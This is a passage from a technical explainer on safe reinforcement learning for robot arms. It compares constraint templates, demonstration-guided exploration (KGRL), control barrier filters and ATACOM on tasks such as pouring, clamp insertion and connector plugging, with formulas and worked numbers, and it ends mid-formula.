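A robot that learns from penalties has to hit the table to learn that it is off limits. Under RL-SCT, a command to move into the table leaves the target at the edge of the permitted region, so the robot can try the command without a collision or penalty. Padalkar and colleagues made the template part of the learner's environment, so for the learning algorithm the edge is a place where some commands have less effect. The constraint therefore works with any standard algorithm, and it applies from the first trial, when the policy is a neural network with random weights.

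The template also supplies a reward for progress. Each phase already has a measure d of the distance left to go, so the reward can be

r_t = r_T + k(d_{t−1} − d_t) − costs,

where r_T is a payment at the end of the trial and k is a constant. For pouring in the 2024 study, k was 200 and success paid 200 points. Moving the thermos a centimetre closer to the mug earned 2 points and moving it back lost them again, so the robot could not collect points by going to and fro.

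### Pouring ping-pong balls

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated KUKA arm that had to tip two ping-pong balls from a thermos into a mug. A trial succeeded only if both balls went in, and it ended at once if the robot hit the table or the mug. The team compared learning with and without the template, and with two kinds of reward. One was given only at the end of the trial. The other also rewarded progress, using either the template's distances or, without a template, a formula the team wrote by hand. They ran ten sessions for each combination with each of two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and truncated quantile critics (TQC).

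| Template | Reward | Trials needed with SAC | Trials needed with TQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | end of trial only | not learned in 1,400 | not learned in 1,400 |
| No | progress, written by hand | 1,200 | 700 |
| Yes | end of trial only | 600 | 1,000 |
| Yes | progress, from the template | 250 | 250 |

With the same kind of reward, the robot always needed fewer trials with the template than without it. But a good reward sometimes helped more than the template did. With TQC, the robot learned sooner from the handwritten reward alone than from the template with a reward given only at the end.

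The saving also depends on the set-up. In the 2023 version of the experiment, which used smaller networks and somewhat different rewards, SAC needed about 600 trials with the handwritten reward instead of 1,200. The template with a progress reward took 250 trials in both versions, so the handwritten reward took 2.4 times as many trials in the 2023 version and 4.8 times as many in the other.

The template had a clearer effect on collisions: there were none when it was used. Without it, the robot trained with SAC hit something in a median of 12 per cent of trials (168 of 1,400) when the reward came only at the end, and in 20 per cent with the progress reward. The robot still spilled a ball in a few early trials with the template, because the constraints make spilling less likely but do not rule it out.

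### A robot that learned not to move

When the robot learned with TQC and no template, it collided in only 2 to 5 per cent of trials, a much lower rate than with SAC. But Padalkar and colleagues found that in many of these sessions it had learned to stay still.

The rewards explain why. When the reward came only at the end, the robot gained 200 points for success, lost 10 for a collision, and lost points for every command in proportion to the command's squared size. A robot that had never succeeded had never received the 200 points, so every attempt in which it moved had scored below zero. Standing still scored zero, which was the best result it had found. With the progress reward, the robot earned points as soon as it moved towards the mug, so it moved more and also collided more.

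A low collision rate during training is therefore weak evidence of safe exploration unless the robot is also learning the task. With the template, the robot both avoided collisions and learned to pour, with either algorithm and either reward.

### Sixteen minutes on a real arm

The team then ran the pouring task on SARA, a seven-jointed arm at DLR, using SAC with the template and its progress reward. In five separate sessions, the robot needed 65 trials on average to reach a 100 per cent success rate. That took 16 minutes, not counting the time to put the balls back. The robot never spilled a ball or hit anything.

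Five sessions of 65 trials gave 325 pours without an accident, which statistically only rules out accident rates above about 1 per cent. We can be more confident about avoiding collisions than spills, because the template kept the thermos's target above the table and the mug in every trial, while the only evidence about spills is that none occurred in those pours.

Padalkar and colleagues decided against running the real arm without the template for comparison, because the collision rates in simulation implied unacceptable wear. The mug was also in a fixed position programmed in advance, so the experiment did not test what happens when a robot has to find the mug itself.

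### Pressing a clamp into a table

Pouring involves no contact if all goes well. For a task that requires contact, the team had the robot insert a grid clamp, a part DLR uses to rearrange factory workstations. Five peg-like heads on the clamp's underside have to enter five holes in a table at the same time and snap into place. The clamp sits slightly differently in the gripper each time, and the arm's position is inexact, so the robot has to find the holes by touch.

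A hand-programmed routine picked up the clamp and carried it to a point above the holes, where the policy took over. The template had a single phase, which fixed the clamp's orientation and confined its position to a box 0.8 by 0.8 centimetres across and 10 centimetres tall. The policy took the clamp's position and the measured contact force as input and set the motion along the three axes.

The team trained the robot with two rewards, in five sessions each. One included a penalty on contact force,

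r_t = r_T + 300(d_{t−1} − d_t) − f²/12 − a²,

where f is the size of the force, a is the size of the command, and success paid 50 points. With force in newtons, a push of 10 newtons costs 8.3 points per time step, so six such steps cancel the payment for success. The other reward was the same without the force term.

The robot learned the task in about 70 trials, or 17 minutes, with either reward. With the penalty, it used much less force during learning. Without the penalty, it reached a success rate of 100 per cent and then began to fail again. The contact force rose after 80 to 90 trials. Padalkar and colleagues observed that the robot kept exploring and often pressed too hard, which made the insertion more likely to fail even though it had already learned the task.

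The force rose even though the box was in place the whole time, because the template limits where the hand may aim, and only the reward discourages it from pressing hard.

### How much force fits inside the box?

A bound on position limits force to some extent. The team does not state the stiffness of its impedance controller, but suppose it were 1,000 newtons per metre. If the clamp were stuck at one side of the box while the policy aimed for the opposite side, the 8-millimetre error would produce a sideways push of 8 newtons.

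The vertical direction is harder to bound. The clamp ends up lower when the heads slide into their holes than when they miss and rest on the table. The box has to include that lower position, or the robot could never finish. But if the heads miss, a target at that height is inside the table. If the box extends 2 centimetres below the height at which the clamp gets stuck, the policy can press with 20 newtons without leaving the permitted region. A shallower box would reduce the force, but it must still include the clamp's position after a successful insertion.

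The box also does little to limit the force of first contact. The clamp can travel up to 10 centimetres before it touches anything. The earlier impact formula gives a force of about 45 newtons when a 4-kilogram hand moving at 10 centimetres per second hits a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre. The projection uses only the target's position, whereas filters that model the robot's motion can also account for speed.

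Such blows would barely show in the published force curves, which plot the mean squared force over each trial. The robot took about ten readings a second, so it would usually miss an impact lasting 28 milliseconds. Even if it recorded one, averaging would mostly hide it. A trial with 139 readings of 2 newtons and one of 40 newtons has the same mean square as a steady push of 3.9 newtons. The curves are good evidence that the penalty reduced sustained pressing, but not that it reduced peak forces.

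The claim of "strong safety guarantees" in the abstract of the 2024 paper is justified for the hand's target position, but not for contact force or even the hand's actual position, because the projection corrects only the target. At the same stiffness, a sideways contact force of 5 newtons moves the hand 5 millimetres from its target. The side of the box is 4 millimetres from its centre, so this force can push the hand out of the box even when the target is at the centre. Restricting the hand to a region also does not protect the elbow.

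Quere describes templates with an optional force limit for each direction, which EDAN can use when it pulls a drawer open. Once the measured force reaches the limit, the target can't advance in that direction, so the robot does not strain its fingers when the drawer reaches its stop. Padalkar and colleagues describe no such limit for the clamp. A limit would have capped sustained pressing during exploration, though with some error, because EDAN estimates force from its joint torques and can be off by 3 newtons when it is touching nothing. It could not have prevented the first impact, because it responds only after force is measured.

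### When the region is wrong

The guarantee prevents collisions only if the region contains no obstacles, and the robot can succeed only if the region contains the goal. In the clamp task, an error of more than 4 millimetres in the assumed position of the holes would have put the correct target outside the box. The policy also could not have corrected for a tilted hole, because the team assumed that the orientation was accurate and locked it.

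Regions usually move with objects, so a mistake about an object becomes a mistake about the region. If a camera places a mug 3 centimetres to the left of its true position, the constraint that should keep the thermos clear of the mug protects the wrong spot and leaves one side of the real mug exposed. Quere lists wrong object detection as one reason a template may produce a bad target. Even then, a separate layer on EDAN limits the hand's speed and the impedance controller softens the contact, which makes a collision milder but does not prevent it.

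Constraints can also contradict each other. The software applies them one after another and, as Quere acknowledges, does not check for conflicts, so the designer has to notice them. If one constraint keeps the hand at least 2 centimetres above a table and the next places it on a line that dips to 1 centimetre, the second undoes the first.

### What a template costs

Designing templates is laborious and takes expertise in robotics, according to *A probabilistic approach for learning and adapting shared control skills*, a 2024 paper from the same institute. Padalkar adds in his dissertation that templates often need several rounds of redesign.

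Padalkar and colleagues reply that a good reward takes as much work as a template. Their handwritten reward for pouring supports this, since they had to split the task into two phases, choose a distance of 4 centimetres at which to switch, reward tilting about the correct axis and penalise tilting about the others. A template requires nearly the same decisions, but the robot is held to them from the first trial, whereas with a reward it learns them by making mistakes.

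The argument is convincing for pouring. The simplest alternative, a reward given only for success, takes almost no effort to write, but the robot never learned from it without a template. However, the experiments did not measure design time, and the pouring template already existed from the work on EDAN. The team mainly hopes to reduce the design effort by reusing templates in this way.

Templates have less of an advantage when nobody knows the right region in advance. Padalkar and colleagues consider RL-SCT a poor fit for juggling or walking. In his dissertation, Padalkar adds intricate assembly to the list and draws part of the task knowledge from human demonstrations instead. He also suggests that models trained on images and text could work out the constraints for a class of objects, such as mugs or connectors. That would save the programmer time, but if the model misjudged a region,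 the software would enforce it as strictly as a correct one.

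## Can the exploration noise itself be made less dangerous?

A hand-written region limits where the robot may aim, but inside it the exploration noise can be as large at the rim of a hole as in the open air above it. By contrast, someone who guides a robot arm through the same insertion five times will take a slightly different route through the air each time but bring the plug to the socket in nearly the same way. Padalkar argues in his dissertation that recordings of such demonstrations effectively specify the constraints of a task. The task constrains the motion tightly where people vary little and leaves room to experiment where they vary a lot.

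*Towards safe and efficient learning in the wild* (Padalkar, Stulp and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with Kernelized Guided Reinforcement Learning (KGRL). The robot explores widely where the demonstrations vary and hardly at all where they are similar, always within hard position limits. A later version, sKGRL, also keeps successive motions close together so that the arm does not jerk.

### A path with a width

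KGRL starts from a *movement primitive*, a reusable path that a robot learns from demonstrations. The approach is well established. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) surveys more than 700 papers from nearly three decades.

A person physically guides the robot's arm through several demonstrations while the robot records the time and the pose of its hand. Software fits a mixture of bell curves to the recordings, which gives a mean pose and a covariance for each moment. The covariance describes how much the pose varies in each direction and which directions vary together. If the hand came in higher in the demonstrations where it also came in further to the left, the robot will explore mostly along that diagonal.

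The *kernelized movement primitive*, which Huang, Rozo and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of that name, turns the means and covariances into a smooth path. A kernel is a function that sets how closely two moments of the movement are tied together. The one in KGRL is

k(t₁, t₂) = exp(−2(t₁ − t₂)²).

With time in seconds, it equals 0.98 for moments 0.1 seconds apart and 0.14 for moments one second apart. Shifting the path at one moment therefore also shifts it at neighbouring moments.

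The policy does not command poses directly. It outputs a *null-space action* ξ, which is a request to shift the path. Roboticists normally use "null space" for motions that leave the main task undisturbed. Here the separation is soft, so a shift can disturb the demonstrated path, but only a little where the variance is small. The planned pose is

y = k\*Aμ + k\*AΣGα + (β/h)(k̂\* − k\*AK̂)ξ,

with A = (K + hΣ)⁻¹ and h = λ + β.

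The term k\*Aμ reproduces the demonstrated path, and the term with ξ adds the policy's shift. The term with G and α enforces the position limits and is zero when no limit is active. μ contains the mean poses, and Σ contains their covariances. K contains the kernel values for every pair of moments on the path, and k\* contains those between the present moment and the path. K̂ and k̂\* are the corresponding values for the moment at which the action applies. The designer chooses the constants λ and β, and a larger β gives the policy more influence.

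The effect is easiest to see for a single moment and a single direction. Measure the position from the demonstrated mean, so that μ = 0, and suppose that no limit is in play. All the kernel values are then 1, and the formula shrinks to

y = βσ² ξ / (1 + (λ + β)σ²),

where σ² is the demonstrated variance. Padalkar set λ and β to 6 in later simulations. The two values of σ below are illustrative.

| | Tight point | Open point |
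|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated spread σ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Variance σ² | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Shift for an action of 1 | 0.0024 | 0.16 |

The same action moves the robot nearly 70 times as far at the open point, although the spread there is only ten times as large. For small spreads, the shift grows with the variance, so halving the spread cuts exploration to a quarter. For very large spreads, the shift levels off at β/(λ + β) of the requested action, which is half here. Neighbouring points on a full path make both shifts smaller.

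### Limits that hold for any action

The designer writes each position limit as a linear inequality, g · y ≥ c. For example, −x ≥ −0.6 keeps x from exceeding 0.6. At every time step, the software solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The solution is the path that best fits both the demonstrations and the policy's output while satisfying every inequality.

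In the one-dimensional example, a request that overshoots the limit ends exactly on it, as with a hand-written box. On a whole path, the kernel spreads the correction over neighbouring moments, so the path bends towards the limit instead of hitting it and stopping abruptly. The planned pose obeys the limits however large the action is, as long as the inequalities do not contradict each other and the solver finishes in time.

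Linear limits can only describe regions with flat sides and no dents or holes, so they cannot exclude an obstacle in the middle of free space. A designer could, however, choose in advance which side the robot should pass on. *EKMP* (2021) extends kernelized movement primitives to nonlinear limits and obstacle avoidance, but for imitating demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning. Padalkar and colleagues leave nonlinear limits in KGRL to future work.

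### Through a narrow passage

The team first tested KGRL on a simulated robot that moved in a plane and had to pass through a narrow gap to reach a goal. After giving it nine demonstrations, the team placed an obstacle on the demonstrated path and made everything beyond x = 0.6 off limits. An episode failed if the robot was stuck in the gap for 20 time steps or had not reached the goal after 400.

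The experiments compared KGRL with two versions of *residual learning*, in which a policy adds a correction to the demonstrated path and the noise is equally large in all directions. One version had no protection, and the other had hand-made filters that stopped the robot 0.02 units short of the walls and the forbidden zone.

| Method | Wall collisions | Entries into the forbidden zone | Reaching the goal |
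|---|---|---|---|
| Residual learning | many | many | unstable, often stuck in the gap |
| Residual learning with filters | none | none | unstable, often stuck in the gap |
| KGRL | none | none | reliable from the start |

KGRL was only as safe as the filtered version, but it learned more reliably and didn't require anyone to specify where the walls were. It enforced the edge of the forbidden zone as a hard limit, but not the walls. The robot avoided the walls because the demonstrations had stayed close together in the gap, which kept the noise small there. If someone had moved a wall closer after the demonstrations, the noise would not have shrunk.

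The success rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the robot only had to reach the goal to succeed, and the demonstrations already led there. The robot still had to learn to go around the obstacle, but the penalty for coming too close was at most 4 points per time step, compared with a reward of 200 points for reaching the goal. When Padalkar repeated the experiment with an image of the scene as the policy's input, the robot learned to avoid the obstacle within 30 episodes.

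### Plugging in a connector

Padalkar and colleagues ran a test with real contact using a BNC connector, a coaxial cable plug that has to be pushed onto its socket and turned until it locks. A person guided the SARA arm through the task five times. Replaying the learned path failed because the arm's position was slightly off and the path contained no information about how the parts behave in contact.

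With KGRL, the policy adjusted the path using the time, the pose and the measured forces and torques. The robot learned to insert and lock the plug in about 45 episodes on average, while the contact forces fell and the episodes became shorter. The team did not test ordinary noise on the real arm, so the result supports the method as a whole but does not show how much the variance scaling contributed.

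From the first episode, four inequalities kept the planned position within 0.002 of the target along both x and y, or 2 millimetres if the unit is the metre. But like the box in the clamp task, they restrict only the planned position, so a sideways contact force can still push the hand past these limits.

The team set no hard limit along the z-axis, on the rotations or on the force. The reward shows how they dealt with those hazards:

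r = −0.01 ξ² − 0.01 f² + r_T,

where f is the measured wrench and r_T is 60 points for success or −50 for a collision, which the arm detects from unusual joint torques. Padalkar writes in his dissertation that enforcing constraints explicitly removes the need to penalise violations. That is true of the position limits, but the robot still had to learn gentle contact from forces it had already produced. A push of 10 newtons cost 1 point per time step, and a single reading of 50 newtons cost 25 points, less than half the payment for success. Training made hard contact less likely without ruling it out.

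### Remembering where the hand has been

KGRL scales the noise but does not smooth it. At each time step, the software plans a stretch of path, shifts it by a newly drawn action, sends only the first pose to the arm and discards the rest. The next plan starts again from the demonstrations and is shifted by an unrelated action, so the hand jumps from one path to another.

sKGRL (the "s" stands for "smooth") adds the last ten measured poses to the beginning of the path and gives them a tiny variance. Low variance means the path must match those poses precisely, so the new path has to run through where the hand has just been. The kernel then keeps the next pose close to the last one.

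In the one-dimensional example, this effect is strong even with only one remembered pose, recorded a tenth of a second earlier. Suppose the robot is at the open point and has strayed 0.1 from the demonstrated mean. KGRL would centre the next pose on the mean. With the remembered pose, the centre is 0.09 from the mean, and an action of 1 shifts the plan by 0.018 instead of 0.16. The robot can still travel far from the mean, but only over many steps.

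Padalkar compared the two methods in the same simulated passage and on the real connector, with ten learning runs each.

| | KGRL | sKGRL |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: total reward | lower | higher |
| Simulation: learning to avoid the obstacle | faster | slower |
| Connector: episodes until every attempt succeeded | 42 | 44 |
| Connector: average jerk in early episodes | high | orders of magnitude lower |
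| Connector: reward after learning | higher | lower |

*Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, and Padalkar measured it over the first ten episodes of a learning run. For motion of a given size, jerk rises with the cube of the frequency, which helps explain such a large reduction. At ten commands a second, independent noise with a typical size of 1 millimetre produces a jerk of about 4.5 metres per second cubed. A slow sway with a period of two seconds moves the hand equally far but produces a jerk of about 0.03, less than a hundredth as much.

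Lower jerk should reduce wear on the gearboxes, but it does not necessarily reduce contact force. The arm has time to follow a slow deviation, as with the cutting robot's once-per-cut noise, and can build up a steady force against a surface.

Learning was slower in simulation because gradual exploration took longer to cover the same area. The lower final reward on the connector matters more for safety. Padalkar attributes it to weaker reactions to contact, because each action took effect over many time steps and sKGRL could not correct the path at once when the force rose. He suggests sending commands more often, or shortening the memory during contact and keeping it long in free space, but has not tested either.

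### Smooth noise without a slower robot

Other methods smooth the noise without changing how the trained robot moves. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2022) presents gSDE, which makes the noise a function of the policy's internal features and redraws that function only every few steps. Redrawing it less often makes the motion smoother but can reduce performance. The team used gSDE to train a tendon-driven robot, a four-legged robot and a model car without simulation. Padalkar objects that the action still jumps whenever the function changes.

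*Fade to... Red?* (2026) tests coloured noise, whose colour describes how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. White noise is independent at every time step, whereas red noise drifts slowly. Across four tasks, red noise gave smoother exploration than gSDE and considerably more efficient learning. The paper distinguishes smooth exploration from smooth final behaviour. After training, the robot carries out the policy's preferred command without noise, so smoothing the exploration noise causes no delay at that stage.

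In sKGRL, the remembered poses remain part of the calculation after training, which makes the robot slow to react. Padalkar compared sKGRL only with KGRL, so it is unclear whether red noise inside KGRL would have reduced jerk as much without slowing the robot's reactions. But red noise alone contains no information about where a deviation is dangerous, so it could move the robot smoothly into a wall.

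### When people vary for other reasons

All of this assumes that variation in the demonstrations shows where it is safe to experiment. Padalkar and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. The variance combines deliberate differences in technique with sensor noise, unsteady hands and chance differences in starting position, and the software cannot separate these sources.

People may also vary their motion to stay safe. Someone guiding a plug into a socket feels the resistance and pushes less deep when the socket is stiff. The recordings for KGRL contained times and poses but no forces, so they would show that the depth varied but not that the person was keeping the force constant. The robot would then vary the depth at random and produce the forces the person had avoided.

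The opposite error slows learning. If everyone demonstrates the same route out of habit, the robot barely explores harmless alternatives. The problem is worse where the task is tight and the demonstrated path is slightly wrong, as it was for the connector. At the tight point in the table, a correction of 0.01 requires an action of about 4, and the reward penalises large actions.

With so few demonstrations, the variance is also a rough estimate. If the poses follow a bell curve, five recordings give a variance between about 0.12 and 2.8 times the true value in 95 per cent of cases. At a tight point, the exploratory shifts could therefore be nearly three times too large or eight times too small. The variance also depends on the coordinate frame. The team measured the poses relative to the last pose of each successful demonstration. If each recording has its own origin, the variance at the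 end is zero, however much people's final poses differed.

The variance among demonstrations doesn't reflect hazards that the demonstrators never met. The simulated obstacle was such a hazard, since the team added it afterwards, and the robot had to learn about it from penalties. Silvério, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives*, distinguish variation among demonstrations from an absence of data, and make the robot more compliant where data are missing. KGRL uses only the variation. Its path also depends only on time, and the demonstrations cover every moment of the movement. If a jammed plug holds the hand somewhere no demonstrator took it, KGRL still sets the noise by elapsed time, to the size that was right for a successful insertion at that moment.

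A designer who knows about such a hazard can add an inequality or reduce the covariance by hand, as Padalkar and colleagues suggest. In *KhGRL*, Fiorini, Padalkar and colleagues instead add human feedback during learning, because uncertainty in the model can slow exploration or produce policies that perform poorly when the environment changes. Both remedies need a person who recognises the danger, and learning from demonstrations was meant to reduce the need for that kind of expertise.

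## Can a filter correct each unsafe action before it is carried out?

A *safety filter* is software between the policy and the robot. It uses a model to predict the effect of each command, passes on the commands that stay within a limit, and changes the others before the robot moves. It works as well for an untrained network as for a trained one because it does not depend on how the policy chose the command. It can also cover hazards that no demonstrator encountered, as long as someone can write them as a formula.

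Active constraints already correct unsafe target positions for the hand before the robot acts on them. A filter that also models motion can slow the hand before it reaches the boundary.

### Braking in proportion to distance

Many filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the robot's state x that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. If the robot moves according to ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the command, every command has to satisfy

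∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. When the policy's command breaks the inequality, the filter finds the nearest one that doesn't:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the inequality.

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the standard guarantee: a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

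Suppose that a hand is a distance d above a table and the policy commands a downward speed v. With h = d, the inequality becomes −v ≥ −αd, or

v ≤ αd.

The nearest permitted speed is simply the smaller of v and αd. The table below uses an α of 2 per second.

| Distance to the table | Speed the policy requests | Speed the filter passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
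| 1 cm | 0.5 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 0 | 0.5 m/s | 0 |

At 10 centimetres, the filter would also reduce an unlikely random downward command of 50 metres per second to 0.2 metres per second. It leaves upward commands unchanged. When there are several limits and directions, the software solves a small quadratic program at each time step instead of picking the smaller of two numbers.

### What the inequality takes for granted

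The guarantee requires a known boundary, a model with bounded error and fast enough control. If the table is a centimetre higher than the designer thought, the hand may still be moving at 2 centimetres per second when it touches the table. For a 4-kilogram hand and a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the earlier formula gives an impact force of about 9 newtons. The filter then keeps allowing downward motion because it calculates that the table is still a centimetre away.

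The arm may also move faster than commanded. If the speed error is at most w, the hand can end up as far as w/α past the boundary, which is 5 millimetres for an error of 1 centimetre per second. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a robot stays within a relaxed version of the safe set despite disturbances. Designers can compensate by adding a margin. For a heavy-duty arm, *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) places the boundary some distance in front of the real wall and ceiling, and allows for imperfect tracking of the commanded velocities.

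Each command applies until the next one. With an α of 20 per second and ten commands a second, a hand 1 centimetre from the table may move towards it at 0.2 metres per second. It travels 2 centimetres before the next command and ends up 1 centimetre inside the table. In this example, the hand stays out of the table only if α times the interval between commands is at most 1.

A policy that commands force needs a different inequality, because a force changes the hand's speed and affects the distance only later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding Force*, describe a version for torque-controlled robots that uses two constants, l₁ and l₂. Applied to the distance of a hand of mass m, the same construction gives

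F ≤ m [l₁l₂ d − (l₁ + l₂) v].

With a mass of 4 kilograms and both constants at 10 per second, a hand at rest 5 centimetres from the table may push with up to 20 newtons. If the hand is 4 centimetres away and moving towards the table at 0.3 metres per second, the limit is −8 newtons, so it has to brake. This limit would prevent the runaway acceleration that a force command causes in free space, provided the motors can supply the braking force. In simulations of a seven-jointed arm, *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (Lawan, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats torque limits as soft constraints, which the calculation can relax when no command satisfies every constraint.

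### Actions that follow the constraint

ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", redefines the robot's actions instead of correcting them afterwards. Its developers illustrate the idea on Robohub with a point that stays on the surface of a sphere because its velocity is always tangent to the sphere.

A limit such as "stay above the table" describes a region and not a surface, so the method first converts it. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0 and add a slack variable μ, which measures how much room is left:

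k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0.

The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. Motion along this surface preserves the equation, so the robot stays within its limit. The slack μ changes at a rate α(μ)u_μ, where u_μ is an extra, virtual command and α(0) = 0. Motion towards the limit therefore slows towards zero as the slack runs out.

For the hand above the table, the slack is the distance d. If the vector that describes the tangent direction has length 1, an action a produces the velocity

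v = a α(d) / √(1 + α(d)²).

One choice for α is e^(βd) − 1. With β at 20 per metre, an action of 1 metre per second moves the hand at 0.99 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, 0.22 at 1 centimetre and 0.02 at 1 millimetre.

The full control law has three terms:

(u_s, u_μ) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + B a.

u_s is the robot's command, and ψ is the rate at which the constraints would change without any command. The matrix J describes how commands change the constraints, and J⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. The first term cancels the drift ψ. The second pulls the robot back, at a rate set by λ, if c = k(s) + μ has moved away from zero. The third applies the policy's action along the tangent directions, which are the columns of B. Computing the command takes a few matrix operations and no optimisation, and the policy learns directly in terms of the converted actions.

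The proof assumes the limits are smooth functions and a safe region exists. It also assumes the robot never reaches more limits at once than it has independent commands, and that its motors can carry out the correction. Since a learning policy draws a new random action at every time step, Liu and colleagues treat the robot as a system that keeps switching between controllers and require a minimum time between switches. They also show that bounded disturbances lead to bounded violations of the limits.

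Real controllers move the robot in small straight steps, so some violation is unavoidable. A 2-centimetre step along the tangent of a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres ends about 2 millimetres outside it. Ten 2-millimetre steps, each redirected along the tangent, end only about 0.2 millimetres outside. The second term of the control law removes this drift before it accumulates.

Liu and colleagues used ATACOM to fine-tune a policy on a real robot arm playing air hockey. Earlier work had only run finished policies on real robots. *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kicki, Tateo and colleagues, 2024) compares ATACOM with a method that plans whole trajectories. In simulation, ATACOM learned quickly but settled on slower hits than the planning method. When each method made 100 hits on a real table, ATACOM scored more goals, but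 the planning method kept the mallet closer to its correct height. Kicki and colleagues suggest that choosing a new action at every step makes a robot more sensitive to noise in its observations.

### Leaving the way out open

ATACOM also slows the robot when it moves away from a limit. A hand 1 millimetre above the table retreats at 2 per cent of the speed the policy commands, so a robot near a limit tends to stay there. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with an extension called ATACOM-DC. For each limit, the software checks whether the sampled action would bring the robot closer. If not, it ignores that limit for the time step, and the hand can retreat at full speed.

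The extension was tested on three simulated tasks, with 15 training runs per method. All methods used the SAC learning algorithm. D-ATACOM is a variant that learns the constraints from data.

| Task | Limits | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| KUKA arm hits an air-hockey puck | joints, table edges, height of the arm above the table | ATACOM |
| Three-jointed planar arm hits a puck | as above | SAC without limits, ATACOM, D-ATACOM |
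| Quadrotor follows a target around a pillar | pillar, flight area, turning rate | SAC without limits, ATACOM |

ATACOM-DC learned faster than ATACOM in every task and generally performed better at the end of training. The benefit was clearest for the KUKA arm, which hit the puck harder and scored more often. The directional rule improved on D-ATACOM when the policy controlled the planar arm's velocity but made no clear difference when it controlled acceleration.

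Magliano and colleagues added up the amounts by which the robot exceeded a limit at each time step of an episode, and called the total the cost. It was close to zero with both ATACOM and ATACOM-DC. ATACOM-DC had a higher cost than ATACOM in the first stage of training, when the robot moved more freely, and a generally lower or similar cost afterwards. SAC, which had no limits enforced, still exceeded them after training in the quadrotor task and in the acceleration-controlled version of the planar task. Like an average force, a summed cost can hide a single serious violation.

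The extension keeps ATACOM's guarantee only if the model and the constraints are perfect. Even in simulation, the KUKA arm's faster motions may have caused small violations, because the model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller. None of the limits concerned contact force, so the results are evidence only about keeping a robot within geometric and speed limits.

### Looking more than one step ahead

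A command can be safe now and still leave the robot with no safe command later. If a hand moves at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 6.25 centimetres to stop, so a filter that first intervenes 3 centimetres from an obstacle acts too late. ATACOM's developers give the example of an animal that can dodge each predator individually but ends up surrounded, and they acknowledge that their method guarantees safety for each step but not for the whole trajectory.

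*Predictive shields* check an action by simulating the robot's motion several steps ahead. In model predictive shielding, one type that Zhang and colleagues describe, the software forecasts whether an action will lead to a violation and, if so, substitutes a recovery action. The robot must compute this forecast while moving, which can take too long for a complex arm. Another type computes in advance which states each planned motion could reach, so during operation it only has to pick the nearest safe plan. This is fast, but the stored results become invalid when the robot's behaviour differs from the model, as happens when contact conditions change.

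### When the task is to touch

If the policy keeps requesting downward motion, the filter in the tabletop example makes the hand's distance to the surface shrink exponentially, so the hand never touches it. This works well for an obstacle but not for a peg that has to enter a hole. To allow contact, the designer could move the boundary below the surface, to the depth at which the force reaches its limit. For a springlike surface of stiffness k, that depth is F_max/k. The table shows the result for a limit of 5 newtons and an α of 2 per second.

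| Surface stiffness | Permitted depth | Permitted speed at first touch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 N/m | 25 mm | 50 mm/s |
| 5,000 N/m | 1 mm | 2 mm/s |
| 50,000 N/m | 0.1 mm | 0.2 mm/s |

The designer would have to know the position of the stiffest surface to within a tenth of a millimetre. A wrong estimate of stiffness is worse. If the designer expects a sponge with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre but the hand meets a surface of 50,000, the filter lets the hand press 25 millimetres deep, which produces a force of 1,250 newtons.

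According to Zhang and colleagues, a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid when the type of contact changes, so the designer may need a separate one for each type.

### Limiting the force itself

Wang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring the force F and using h = F_max − F. They start from a rough guess K of the stiffness and continually estimate how far the measured force departs from it. Along one axis, the permitted speed into the surface is

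v ≤ [l (F_max − F) − z − σ] / K,

where l is a constant, z is the estimated rate at which the departure changes, and σ is a bound on the error of that estimate.

In tests of the filter, a UR3e arm pressed on a spring, a sponge and combinations of the two. The guess for the stiffness was 200 newtons per metre, and the spring's surface was 11 millimetres higher than the height set in the filter. An ordinary compliant controller exceeded the force limits of 3 to 5 newtons, while the filtered one stayed within them. The filter also kept the force below 9 newtons when a force controller's target was 4 newtons.

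All these materials were soft, which matters because the arm received new data only 50 times a second. If l is 10, the force limit is 5 newtons, the measured force is 3 newtons, and z and σ are zero, the permitted speed is 0.1 metres per second. At that speed, the hand moves 2 millimetres between readings. This movement adds 0.4 newtons if the surface has the guessed stiffness, but 100 newtons if its stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre.

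The proof excludes such surprises by assuming a known bound on how abruptly the departure from the model can change. A designer who sets this bound high enough for steel has to accept that the hand will press very cautiously on a sponge. The proof also covers only contact, so it does not limit how fast the hand arrives.

Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, include the approach in their model. Between rigid bodies, either the gap or the force is zero. They replace this rule with

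force × gap = κ,

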